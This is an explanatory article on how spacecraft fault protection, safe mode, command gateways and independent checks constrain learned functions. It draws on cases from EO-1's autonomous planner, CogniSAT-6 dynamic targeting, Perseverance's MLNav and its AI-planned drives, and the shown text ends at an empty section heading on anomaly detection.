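# Keeping learned functions on spacecraft subordinate to fault protection and an independent safe mode

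## How a spacecraft protects itself and where a learned function can sit

A spacecraft has a platform and a payload. The platform keeps the spacecraft pointed, powered, warm and in radio contact, and the payload is the camera, radar or laser that the mission exists to operate. Flight software, the conventional program on the platform's computer, runs the spacecraft and sends commands to its hardware. Ground operators usually supervise it only during scheduled contacts, so the platform also carries fault protection, which consists of onboard monitors that detect dangerous states and fixed responses that act on them without waiting for an operator. European texts often call this FDIR, for fault detection, isolation and recovery.

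Spacecraft also increasingly carry learned functions, which are software components whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules that engineers wrote. These components choose what to photograph, look for anomalies in sensor readings, and schedule power and storage. Since 2025, a few neural networks have also steered satellites. Whether a mistake results in the loss of one picture or of the spacecraft depends largely on what the component can command, what checks its output, what that check shares with the component, and how operators can take back control.

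Lunar Flashlight, a satellite of 12 by 24 by 36 centimetres that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed to look for water ice at the Moon's south pole, has the usual parts of a spacecraft platform. McDonald and Lightsey's *Fault Management in Small Satellites* lists a radiation-hardened computer, a radio, an attitude control unit (attitude is the direction the spacecraft points), thrusters, and a power system with four solar panels and a lithium-ion battery. ARMADILLO, a debris-detecting satellite in the same paper, measured its attitude with a gyroscope, Sun sensors and a magnetometer. It turned using three reaction wheels (flywheels that rotate the satellite when their own speed changes) and three magnetorquers (coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field). Thermal control, mostly heaters and radiating surfaces, keeps parts such as the battery and the propellant within the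 temperatures they tolerate.

These functions tend to fail together. When a satellite loses its attitude, its panels turn away from the Sun, the battery drains, the heaters shut off, and the radio may stop transmitting before operators on the ground have found the fault. A component with no electrical connection to the battery can therefore still drain it by pointing the satellite badly, so a wiring diagram alone does not show how much harm a learned function could do.

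### From a low battery to a recovered spacecraft

NOS3 is a NASA simulator in which teams run small-satellite flight software against simulated hardware. One of its training exercises, NOS3's *Scenario* (2025), simulates a low-battery emergency and is a good worked example, although it involves no machine learning. The satellite begins an evening pass over the United States at 65 per cent charge, just after operators have run a routine check of the power system and activated science mode. The charge falls as expected while the instrument runs, but it keeps falling after the instrument stops, with night approaching.

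The sequence starts with a sensor reading, such as the battery voltage that the power system reports in a regular data packet. *Limit Checker*, an application in NASA's reusable core Flight System software, compares such values with fixed thresholds and can start a stored command script when a value crosses its limit. In a companion exercise from NOS3, a watchpoint compares one value with one limit, and an actionpoint combines watchpoints with logical operators. The software evaluates the actionpoint once per second. If the result is true, it runs a stored sequence of commands and sends the ground a short message. The watchpoint finds its value only by byte position in the packet, so if an engineer miscounts that position, the software compares an unrelated number with the limit and the check provides no protection.

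In NOS3's *STF QuickLook* the 60 per cent limit corresponds to 24,240 millivolts and the 90 per cent limit to 24,960. Thirty percentage points of charge span only 0.72 volts, about 3 per cent of the reading, so a transmitter that briefly pulls the voltage down can make the battery look much emptier than it is. Engineers commonly deal with this by adding a persistence count, the number of successive evaluations for which a condition must hold before the response starts. The exercise specifies none. With a count of five, say, a three-second dip would not trigger the response, and the response to a real fault would come a few seconds late. That delay does not harm a battery, but it might harm a satellite that is spinning up under a stuck thruster. Lunar Flashlight's test campaign, as McDonald and Lightsey describe it, included a fault persistence test on the flight unit and a test of the under-voltage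 lock-out, which disconnects loads when the supply voltage drops too far.

The first response is local. At 60 per cent, the flight software pauses science and opens power switches 0 and 1. In the exercise, this works as designed but does not help, because switch 7, which should have been unused, is drawing a good deal of power. A stray command in the operators' own test script had closed it, and the stored response covered only the two switches its author expected to be on.

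The trainee then has to build the missing layer, a second limit that opens all eight switches and puts the satellite into safe mode when the battery falls to 40 per cent. The mission's avionics team expects the battery to be recoverable as long as it stays above 25 per cent, and the 15 percentage points between the two levels should carry the satellite through a night.

Safe mode is a reduced state in which the spacecraft maintains power, temperature, a stable attitude and a radio link while it waits for instructions from the ground. NASA's design practice *Fault Protection* describes safing (the entry into safe mode) as a general-purpose response that both the system level and individual subsystems can start. A general response is useful because the spacecraft can act without diagnosing the fault. The 40 per cent limit needs only a voltage reading. The same switches open whether the voltage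 falls because of a stray line in a script, a failing instrument or a learned scheduler that books too many observations.

People do the diagnosis. The operators look through the power telemetry, find switch 7 on, command it off and watch the drain stop. They then trace the command to the script, correct it, and test the new protection in the simulator before sending it up. NASA's *On-Orbit Fault Recovery*, a guidance page for small-satellite teams, gives the same order: isolate the fault, find its root cause from telemetry and knowledge of the system, recover, and keep it from recurring.

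A voltage limit does not help if the software that checks it has stopped. The computer therefore has a watchdog timer, a countdown that working software must keep restarting. If the software hangs, the countdown expires and resets the computer. In the core Flight System, according to the *cFS Training* slides, an application named Health and Safety restarts the watchdog's countdown, makes sure that critical tasks check in, and detects programs that use too much processor time. Because a watchdog only establishes that the software is still running, it will not detect a neural network that produces wrong outputs on time.

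If a monitor resets the spacecraft because an instrument is broken, and that monitor is still active after the restart, the spacecraft can keep resetting forever. In the companion exercise, NOS3 avoids this by starting up in safe mode with that monitor, called an actionpoint, turned off.

The command-loss timer covers the case where every onboard reading looks normal but the ground cannot reach the spacecraft. Each command from the ground restarts the timer. If it expires, the spacecraft starts recovery actions, such as switching antennas or receivers or entering safe mode.

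### How often safe mode happens, and what it costs

Travis Imken and colleagues at JPL collected 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which left Earth in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted these records with Weibull distributions, a family that reliability engineers often use for times to failure:

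$$F(t) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\theta}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that the next event has happened by time $t$, $\theta$ sets the time scale and $\beta$ sets the shape. For the time between safe-mode entries, the fit gave $\theta$ = 227.9 days and $\beta$ = 0.867, which imply a mean of 245 days and an 80 per cent chance of another entry within 400 days. The same parameters give a median of only about 150 days. Because $\beta$ is below one, an entry is more likely soon after the last one than later, even though the dataset leaves out cascades, in which one safing event sets off the next.

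Recovery took about 56 hours on average, and the chance of recovering within 72 hours was 71.5 per cent according to the fit. A mixture of two Weibull curves matched the recovery times better, with about one recovery in twenty falling in a narrow cluster around 220 hours (about nine days).

The averages are rough because the fits treat every event as independent and drawn from one population, regardless of the spacecraft's size or whether it was bound for the Moon or the Kuiper Belt. Pujari and colleagues also trained a Gaussian process, a machine-learning model that accounts for such differences. Its mean prediction for a proposed Mars orbiter ranged from 50 to 700 days between events. The total outage also includes the time before anyone notices the event. Their simulated orbiter had one scheduled contact every three days and needed 12 hours to resume normal work after the recovery. Satellites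 in low Earth orbit usually have more frequent contacts, so these durations do not apply directly to them.

Safe mode is therefore fairly routine for deep-space missions, but it interrupts their work each time. According to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, the Juno spacecraft entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025 during a flyby of Jupiter, and its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, count unnecessary entries into safe mode as a loss of mission performance and consider the present architecture unsustainable as spacecraft become more autonomous. They are simulating an alternative that diagnoses the faulty part and continues with the redundant parts that still work.

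They also note that designers have traditionally built fault protection to tolerate a single fault. If a sensor fails and a learned function that reads it then starts to produce bad outputs, the spacecraft has two faults at once.

### Four degrees of authority

How much fault protection has to catch depends on where a learned function's output goes. The main European guidance is the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, a body in which the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations write common standards. The handbook adopts three levels of autonomy from aviation, in which the machine assists a human, works together with a human, or acts with greater independence. These levels describe how much of a decision the human makes. For judging the danger to a spacecraft, it is more useful to classify learned functions by what stands between their output and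 the hardware, which gives four degrees.

At the lowest level of authority, a learned function only reports results, such as an image label or an odd temperature, to a log or to the ground. A wrong report can mislead an operator, but it has no effect on board as long as no onboard software acts on it. If an engineer adds a watchpoint that reads the anomaly flag and starts safing, the function can do more than report, and a false alarm can end a flyby.

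At the next level up, the learned function ranks options that operators or conventional software have already prepared and found acceptable. Any single choice can then be no worse than the worst acceptable option, but options that are safe alone may be unsafe together. For example, ten observations that each fit the energy budget can empty the battery when the ranking places them one after another.

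At the third degree, the function requests actions. A request is an output that another component may refuse, unlike a command, which hardware carries out. Requests work best through a command gateway, a single interface where conventional software can check them or shut them off. The check can be crude, as in an ECSS example where a model suggests an angle for the solar panels. Temperature sensors on the spacecraft's body show which side faces the Sun, so simple code can tell whether the suggested angle is roughly right.

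At the highest degree the function commands hardware within limits. A network that steers a satellite may send new values to the reaction wheels many times a minute, too fast for a person to review and sometimes too fast for an elaborate check, so conventional software or a circuit enforces bounds instead. ECSS describes a rule that prevents propulsion pressure from exceeding the rating of the pipes, and an electrical switch that trips on excessive current. Two more developed versions of the idea are runtime assurance, in which a separately designed monitor overrides a controller before it breaks a safety limit, and the safety cage, a monitor that triggers a fallback when a learned function leaves its predefined bounds. Bounds on single commands are not enough, since a small torque that is permissible at every instant will eventually run a wheel up to its maximum speed if it always acts in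 the same direction. Some limits therefore have to apply to accumulated quantities such as wheel speed, propellant use or charge.

A learned function's degree of authority depends on how it is connected to the spacecraft, not on its algorithm. The same network, with the same weights, can provide reports during one mission and issue commands during the next.

### Separation, and what still leaks

Limits on the output do not help if the learned function can disturb the platform in another way, such as by overwriting the memory that stores the limits. The most thorough remedy is to separate the two physically, giving the learned function its own computer, a narrow data link to the platform, and a power switch that the platform controls. Fault protection can then use the switch to stop the function without relying on the function to respond. The failing-instrument exercise from NOS3 works this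 way, with a stored sequence that disables the instrument's application, opens the instrument's switch at the power system and restarts the flight software.

Lunar Flashlight went further for its payload. McDonald and Lightsey describe separate power systems for the platform and the laser, each with its own battery. The reason was the laser's high power consumption, not distrust of software. The separation is still useful because the laser can drain its own battery without draining the radio's, provided that the charging connection between the systems works properly.

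A second computer adds mass, power use and expense. If the learned function and its protection share a computer, engineers can still separate them logically. Memory protection is a hardware function that blocks a program from writing outside its own region of memory. A partitioned operating system adds fixed time slots, so a program stuck in an endless loop uses up only its own slot. But the programs still share the processor, its power supply and the operating system. A defect in any of these can cause a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a function and the protection meant to catch its errors. For software in its second-highest criticality category, ECSS therefore advises running the learned function and its safety cage on hardware that limits what they share, including power supply, memory and data interfaces.

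Some sharing survives even a careful design, since both computers sit in the same box and draw on the same Sun.

| Shared resource | How trouble spreads | Common countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Power | An extra load drains the battery, like switch 7 in the low-power exercise | A switch and a current limit on the platform's side |
| Processor time | A long computation delays attitude control or the monitors | Fixed time slots and a check for programs that hog the processor |
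| Data bus | A faulty unit floods the line, and sensor readings arrive late | Scheduled transmissions and a way to cut the unit off |
| Heat | Sustained computing warms neighbouring equipment | A temperature limit that opens the power switch |
| Storage | Results and logs fill the memory that health data also needs | Quotas and a reserved area for the platform |

NASA's *Fault Protection* practice requires an instrument's internal protection to comply with the spacecraft's requirements if it depends on non-standard services from another subsystem, or if an internal failure has effects outside the instrument, such as a change in power state, momentum, or support to other instruments. Momentum is the easiest of these to overlook. A learned function on a separate payload computer, behind its own switch, still affects the whole vehicle if it is allowed to request that the satellite turn towards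 a better target.

### Why ordinary verification falls short

This separation would matter less if engineers could show in advance that a learned function will behave correctly. For conventional flight software, they write requirements, test each one, inspect the code and measure how many of its branches the tests exercised. ECSS finds that much of this does not apply to learned functions. Inspecting the code of a complex model makes no sense, because the weights, the numbers set during training, determine its behaviour.

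Developers often use machine learning for problems that are hard to specify. For example, nobody can list what every cloud looks like under every angle of sunlight. The training data serve as the specification instead, so any gap in the data is a gap in the specification that reviewers cannot find by reading.

Testing can measure a learned function's error rate, but the rates it can demonstrate are far above what safety requirements allow. ECSS cites the aviation requirement that a catastrophic event occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Its rule of thumb for a very good classifier is an F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, above 0.9. This gap is hard to close with more tests. If a network passes $n$ independent trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is still about $3/n$. After 3,000 trials without an error, the true rate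 could still be one in a thousand, which for a controller that acts once per second means an error about every 17 minutes.

Those trials also measure performance only on inputs like the ones tested. ECSS recommends testing with data from outside the training distribution, with added noise, and with subsets chosen for their danger. After launch, sensors age and the vehicle changes. One of the handbook's examples is an attitude controller designed for a full set of engines, which no longer steers properly once one engine has failed. A fault is by nature an unfamiliar situation, so a learned function is likely to be least reliable when the spacecraft is already in difficulty.

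Mathematical proof can in principle cover inputs that no one has tried. A verifier takes a permitted region of inputs, computes a region that contains every output they could produce, and checks that this output region lies inside the safe zone. ECSS calls this ongoing research. It reports that verification becomes difficult even for shallow networks and can take more computing than training, and it suggests confirming the results by sampling.

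Radiation in space can disrupt a learned function's inputs and the memory that holds it in the same hours, a problem that is absent on the ground. A charged particle can flip a bit in memory, and ESA reports that the error counters on its spacecraft jump by tens per day during solar particle events. One such event in March 2012 also blinded Venus Express's star trackers, the cameras that help orient the spacecraft, for five days.

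*Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware* (Reistle and Hamlin, 2026) treats an upset as a generally brief outage from which the component recovers. But when a bit flips in a stored weight, the network keeps running, and the weight stays wrong until error-correcting memory repairs it or the software reloads it. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Engineers often compress weights to 8-bit integers to fit a network onto a small computer. These integers can't reach such extreme values, though one flip can still shift a weight by half its range. ECSS suggests deliberately flipping bits in the weights during testing, and protecting the result with voting or with several models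 in parallel.

None of these methods is conclusive, so ECSS recommends treating the learned function as a black box and analysing what happens to the system when its output is missing, late or wrong. European practice grades software by the consequences of failure, from A down to D, and the handbook excludes category A. Software whose failure could lose the mission falls into category B if nothing compensates for it, and into C if hardware, an operating procedure or other software does. Compensating software must itself meet category B, so the stricter requirements apply to it instead of the learned function. ECSS also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because both functions could fail from the same cause. The handbook concentrates on models trained from collected data, so engineers who train a controller by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error against a reward, have less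 written guidance.

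## Choosing observations on Earth Observing-1

Two decades before ECSS recommended putting conventional checks around components that nobody can fully verify, JPL engineers did this on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. Their Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment let onboard software choose some of the satellite's targets. It began in 2003 and became the satellite's main operations system in November 2004. The team published its safety analysis and described several failures in detail, none of which came from a bad choice of target.

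### A second look at Mount Erebus

*Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, gives the timetable of one such choice. At 13:40 GMT on 7 May 2004, EO-1 photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. Between 13:50 and 14:18 the software copied the image into working memory, and by 14:47 an image classifier had found increased heat. By 15:03 the planner had scheduled a second picture, dropping an observation of the volcano Stromboli to make room. A summary reached the ground at 15:58, and the satellite photographed Erebus again at 20:10. When people made these decisions, the same response normally took 12 to 26 days.

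The Erebus detection probably involved no machine learning. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, all but one of the experiment's image algorithms applied simple thresholds to the brightness in a few spectral bands. The volcano algorithm then compared the number of hot pixels with the number in an earlier image. Chien and colleagues write that some of the classifiers came from support vector machines, a method that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between classes, but do not say which. So learned functions helped to choose targets on EO-1, but they were a small part of the system. The planner and the executive described below were not learned and worked from models of the spacecraft that engineers had written.

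Classifiers on EO-1, learned or not, could only send goals, such as "photograph this target again", to the planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning). CASPER added the necessary activities to its schedule and checked for conflicts with its model of power, data storage, instrument modes and pointing. It then revised the schedule until no conflicts remained. This took tens of minutes with the roughly four million instructions per second available to the experiment, even though the team had modeled only a handful of resources.

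Ground control limited the choice in advance by calculating when EO-1 would pass over each target and how the satellite would have to point, then uploading the results as a table. It also had to upload any follow-up scene before the classifier ran. Operators kept control of the momentum in the reaction wheels because EO-1 had three wheels instead of four, which made managing the momentum too complex for the planner. A misclassification could therefore waste an observation on the wrong target, but it could not make the satellite point in a way that ground control had not already calculated.

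CASPER passed its activities to an executive, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), which expanded them into individual commands. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues) describes three checks that SCL made on each command. It compared the spacecraft's current state with the command's prerequisites before sending it, then checked that the command had arrived, and after a delay checked that it had taken effect. CASPER reacted slowly, but it planned over many orbits and so could prevent the recorder from filling up later in the day. SCL generally did not model the future, but it reacted within seconds and could stop a planned command whose prerequisites were no longer met.

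Spacecraft data reached SCL at varying rates, and JPL reports that the team left out several of these checks for time-critical commands. For those commands, SCL gave little more protection than an ordinary stored sequence.

SCL could reach the flight software only through the Autonomy Flight Software Bridge, which translated SCL's messages into flight software commands. Cichy, Chien and colleagues explain in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* that this single interface let operators easily switch the experiment's control of the satellite on and off. The bridge reported whether the path was open, so operators could verify that their order had worked. They could also shut down one component or all of the autonomy software from the ground.

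The flight software handled commands from the bridge like real-time commands from the ground, and its fault protection could reject a dangerous command from either source. If a sequence pointed the instruments at the Sun, fault protection aborted the manoeuvre. If a sequence used too much power, fault protection switched off non-essential equipment and turned the satellite to collect more sunlight. The engineers knew that fault protection was not foolproof and tried not to rely on it. They also ran the experiment on the data recorder's processor, so a crash would not stop the main computer. After each early flight test, they reset that processor, which restarted with its original software.

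### The published safety analysis

Before the flights, specialists in each subsystem studied the commands the experiment could issue and listed the ways it could harm the spacecraft. For each hazard, they considered safeguards in the operators' procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. The team implemented every safeguard it could add with reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues give the analysis for two of the hazards.

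An instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long. The limit was 19 minutes for Hyperion, which records many narrow bands of colour, and 60 minutes for the Advanced Land Imager (ALI). Operators checked that a turn-off command followed every turn-on command within the limit. CASPER planned both commands as parts of one activity and kept the time between them within the limit. SCL timed the instrument and sent a turn-off command if it ran too long. Fault protection shut down an instrument left on past its limit. It also monitored Hyperion's temperature directly, which would still protect the instrument if someone had entered the 19-minute limit incorrectly.

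The other hazard was sunlight entering an open instrument. Operators verified the satellite's orientation for every period when the covers were open. CASPER scheduled manoeuvres only while the covers were closed, and SCL blocked manoeuvre scripts if the covers were open. If the instruments pointed near the Sun with their covers open, fault protection put the spacecraft into safe mode.

Four safeguards protect much less if they share mistakes. Suppose each one misses one dangerous command in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all four will miss the same command one time in a hundred million. If two of the safeguards always fail together, the rate rises to one in a million. On EO-1, CASPER and SCL shared many constraints, and Cichy and colleagues describe a tool that generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two layers consistent, but it also copied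 any errors in that part of the model into SCL's checks.

In their own example, they write in both the text and the code comments that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but the CASPER constraint and the SCL check both require it to be closed. This may be only a slip in the comments, but if the constraint were wrong, the generated check could not reveal the error. The flight software's fault protection provided a more independent check because it existed before the experiment and did not come from this tool.

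Testing could not cover all the combinations either. The team identified 38 parameters that described the spacecraft's state and the observations it might have to make. With only a normal and a failed value for each, there would be $2^{38}$ combinations, or about 270 billion, but JPL estimated there was time for only about 2,400 two-hour runs. The engineers instead varied one parameter at a time, which took about 150 cases, and planned a reduced set of fewer than 100 cases for pairs of parameters. They ran most tests on ordinary workstations, which could exercise the models but not the timing. Even the three testbeds that ran the real flight software had no instruments attached.

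### Four anomalies

JPL counted about 25 anomalies by July 2005, four of which resulted in a lost scene. Anomalies were generally more frequent after new software releases, and the most common cause was an incorrect model of the spacecraft in CASPER and SCL. Tran and colleagues describe four cases in detail, none of which involved a classifier mislabeling an image.

On 1 April 2004, EO-1 photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. It was meant to copy the image into memory, then run one classifier immediately and another an hour later. The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL's completion check time out, so SCL recorded a failure. CASPER had already committed to running the first classifier and could no longer withdraw it, but SCL blocked it because its prerequisite appeared to be missing. CASPER then removed the second classifier from the schedule. The layers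 responded correctly to the recorded failure, but the record was wrong, and the image went unprocessed. The engineers concluded that SCL should have used several readings to decide whether the copying had finished.

On 15 July 2004, the satellite was due to send its stored images to the ground and then erase them from the recorder. SCL would not turn on the transceiver, the unit that handles the radio link, unless its voltage and current were already at the correct level. These readings were valid only after the transceiver was on, so the condition could never be met. The testbed had no transceiver, and the simulator always supplied the readings of one that was already on, so the error passed every test. SCL also did not erase the images, because no transmission had taken place, and this saved the data. Operators noticed the warnings and started the transmission themselves. The team removed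 the faulty constraint.

In the anomaly of 31 January 2005, CASPER deleted a ground contact from the schedule. Several hours before the anomaly, operators had made an unscheduled contact, sending commands without first receiving a signal from the satellite, and had turned the transceiver on by hand. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to be turned on only when it was off, and off only when it was on. The next scheduled contact included a command to turn it on, but CASPER now recorded it as already on, so it deleted the contact to resolve the conflict. The operators turned the transceiver off when they had finished, but CASPER did not restore the contact because its start time was too close. To prevent a repeat, the team removed the constraint on switching the transceiver too, judging that this posed no risk to the spacecraft.

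On 26 February 2005, after the satellite had photographed part of Peru, SCL commanded the ALI's cover to close. The cover closed, but a spike in processor load kept SCL from updating its record, so SCL sent the command again. The experiment's programs had no priority over the flight software's tasks on the shared processor. The repeated command did no harm because the cover was already closed, but repeating a thruster command would be dangerous because it would add a second push. Tran and colleagues suggest comparing two measurements before concluding that a cover has failed to close. Hyperion's covers already had one sensor that detected whether they were open or closed and another that measured how far they had opened.

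In July and January the constraints were wrong, while in April and February the checks used wrong information. The usual response to doubt was to refuse or remove an activity. That is safe for a photograph, which the satellite can take another day, but can be harmful for an activity the spacecraft needs, such as turning on its radio.

Another monitor of the same kind would not necessarily have caught these faults. Livingstone 2, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center that used a model to diagnose spacecraft faults, flew on EO-1 from autumn 2004. It was not running during the four anomalies, and because it modelled only the spacecraft, it could not have detected a fault inside CASPER or SCL.

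### Protecting ground contacts from the scheduler

Losing one contact was tolerable for EO-1, which had about five a day, each lasting ten minutes. Operators could also command the flight software without going through CASPER. On a deep-space mission with one contact every week or several weeks, the same deletion could leave a fault unattended for a long time. If a broken sensor had kept reporting the transceiver as on, CASPER might also have found the same conflict with every later contact and deleted them all.

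A small timing difference could also cause the planner to find a false conflict. Chien and colleagues give the example of equipment scheduled to turn on at 10:00. SCL sends the command a little early to allow for delays. If the equipment responds before 10:00, CASPER counts its power use twice, once as current use and once as the use planned from 10:00. In the worst case, this produces an apparent shortage later in the schedule, and CASPER deletes activities to resolve it. The shortage disappears at 10:00, but by then it may be too late to carry out a deleted activity.

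The scheduler should therefore not be able to delete contacts. The simplest protection is to give it a fixed list of contacts and require it to fit everything else around them. A separate timed sequence in the flight software can then turn on the transmitter even if the scheduler has crashed. The receiver should stay on outside the scheduler's control, because the spacecraft needs it to receive the command that switches the scheduler off. A real power shortage may still justify cancelling a transmission, but fault protection should make that decision because it can measure the battery directly.

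EO-1's ground planners already had a rule of this kind. If a possible follow-up photograph conflicted with a downlink, they kept the first photograph and removed the classifier from the schedule so that it could not trigger the follow-up. CASPER had no such rule on board to save the contact in January.

Manual commands also need some protection. Chien and colleagues note that the autonomy software registered operators' actions as unexplained changes in the spacecraft, and they wanted to suppress its reactions. On EO-1, this could have meant closing the bridge before an unscheduled contact and having CASPER rebuild its schedule afterwards from fresh readings. Tran and colleagues suggest that the planner could wait to resolve a conflict until it has to. In January, that delay would have given the operators time to turn off the transceiver, which would have removed the conflict. The team had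 started work on this feature, but it was still experimental and never flew on EO-1.

### Ninety seconds on CogniSAT-6

EO-1 took six and a half hours to return to Erebus. JPL's more recent work, called dynamic targeting, aims to choose and take the better picture during a single pass. It first flew on CogniSAT-6, a small satellite launched in March 2024. Open Cosmos built and operates it, the Irish company Ubotica developed its AI payload, and JPL developed the targeting software. In July 2025 the satellite used this software to avoid photographing clouds, and it had completed eight test runs by the end of August.

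*Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the satellite tilts its only camera 40 to 50 degrees forward to photograph the ground it is about to cross. A convolutional neural network, a type of learned function common in image analysis, marks the clouds. Ordinary code then averages the result along the direction of flight and finds the strip with the least cloud. The satellite tilts back towards the ground below it during this analysis, which must finish within six seconds. The whole sequence takes 60 to 90 seconds.

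Each strip corresponds to a roll angle, a sideways tilt, in a table that the ground has computed for that pass, so the network does not calculate how the satellite should move. The table also allows for the Earth's rotation, which at the equator moves the ground by about 42 kilometres in 90 seconds. If every angle in the table is safe, a mistake by the network can produce a cloudy picture but not a dangerous attitude. This is much like EO-1's table of targets, except that the ground has to look for conflicts before the pass because there is no time for a planner to spend tens of minutes doing so.

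The onboard software starts the turn by issuing repointing commands, according to *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025), and the attitude control system then moves the satellite. The team does not describe a separate component that could refuse the chosen angle, as the flight software on EO-1 could. A simple check could confirm that the angle is in the table, that the result arrived in time and that the battery can support the manoeuvre, and leave the camera pointing straight down if any of these conditions fails.

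JPL plans to look for storms, wildfires and volcanic eruptions in its next tests, according to its article *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*. A larger project, Federated Autonomous Measurement (FAME), is meant to coordinate observations across many spacecraft. JPL planned a one-year demonstration for 2026 and 2027, to be extended later to 50 platforms. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) includes volcanic plumes among FAME's targets, but notes that few spacecraft have sensors agile enough for this work. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026), another JPL study, adds data from satellites in much higher orbits, which can give a planner more warning than a camera that looks 90 seconds ahead.

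Some researchers also want to make the planner a learned function. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) compares learned planners, under an energy limit, with simpler rules such as always sampling the most valuable visible location. On EO-1, the planner helped check the classifier's requests. If a learned planner replaces it, another component has to enforce the constraints. This could be a shield that removes unsafe actions before the planner chooses.

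### Ranking paths on Mars

A rover has a similar problem when it chooses a path, but a wrong choice can damage the vehicle rather than waste a picture. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars uses a conventional driving program called ENav. It makes a height map from pairs of camera images, ranks possible paths by how quickly they lead to the goal, and then checks the best ones for collisions using Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Abcouwer, Daftry and del Sesto (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, say ACE is crucial for the rover's safety but requires a lot of computation. If the top-ranked paths all fail, the rover spends a lot of time checking paths it cannot use.

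Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022), in *MLNav*, used a neural network to improve the order of the list. The network takes the height map and predicts, for each location and eight possible headings, how likely ACE is to find a collision. The planner then ranks each path $\xi$ by a combined cost:

$$C(\xi) = \alpha\, C_{\text{goal}}(\xi) + \beta\, C_{\text{proxy}}(\xi)$$

$C_{\text{goal}}$ is mainly the estimated time to the goal, $C_{\text{proxy}}$ is the collision cost that the network predicts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative weight. The planner runs ACE on the path with the lowest cost. If that path fails, the planner tries the next one. The rover can execute only a path that has passed ACE.

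The network reached 95.1 per cent accuracy on validation data. A rover that relied on the network alone would need far higher accuracy, but here an error changes only the order in which ACE examines the paths. ACE rejects a dangerous path even if the network ranks it first. If the network ranks a good path last, the planner may run out of time, in which case the rover stops.

The team tested MLNav in simulation. On difficult artificial terrain, MLNav raised the success rate from 69.9 to 72.5 per cent and cut collision checks from 377 to 283. On easy terrain, it cut checks only from 275 to 262, and the success rate fell slightly, from 100 to 99.5 per cent. On terrain data that Perseverance had recorded on Mars, MLNav needed only about a tenth as many checks, although it had been trained only on artificial terrain.

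Daftry and colleagues say that the chosen path is safe regardless of how well the network performs, but this is true only to the extent that ACE and its inputs are correct. The network and ACE use the same height map, so neither can account for a rock missing from it. The network also learned from ACE's results, so it has no independent knowledge of what ACE overlooks. For example, a clearance check based on the shape of the ground may not detect soft sand. MLNav keeps the protection that ENav already had and finds a usable path with less computation, but it does not add an independent check for hazards.

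### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025 used a much more general model, which ran on Earth. Human planners normally give the rover a series of waypoints, generally no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers planned these drives with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic that can analyse images as well as text. Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a route with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model also wrote the drive commands in the rover's own command language and revised its route after criticising its first attempts.

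Self-criticism is a weak check because the model can repeat the same mistake when it reviews its work. Before sending the plan to Mars, JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. This showed whether the commands worked with the flight software and where the rover was likely to go. The engineers also reviewed the route themselves.

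Anthropic describes one correction from that review, at a narrow corridor where the rover's ground-level cameras showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital pictures did. The rover drivers used the ground-level images, which the model had not received, to divide that part of the route more precisely. JPL's description of a route created without input from human route planners therefore applies only to the draft. The review was useful here because the drivers had information that the model lacked, whereas MLNav's network and collision check use the same map.

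Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Its onboard navigation could still steer around obstacles between the waypoints, so the AI model never controlled the wheels directly. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that the engineers needed to make only minor changes and expect the method to halve route-planning time. The two drives show that the procedure can work, but they are too few to establish how often the model makes a dangerous mistake or how often the reviewers would miss one.

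## Detecting anomalies in ESA telemetry

On EO-1 and Perseverance, conventional software or people checked what the learned functions proposed. An anomaly detector instead reads the spacecraft's telemetry for signs of a fault, and engineers may connect it so that its alarm starts a protective response. Most detectors run on the ground, where telemetry arrives in batches during contacts, but operators increasingly want them on board, where an alarm does not have to wait for the next contact.

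Fixed limits already catch many faults with little computation. They miss faults where every reading stays within its permitted range but the pattern is wrong, such as when two channels that normally move together slowly drift apart. Engineers usually have to find these by eye, which is slow and error-prone.

### How engineers labelled the data

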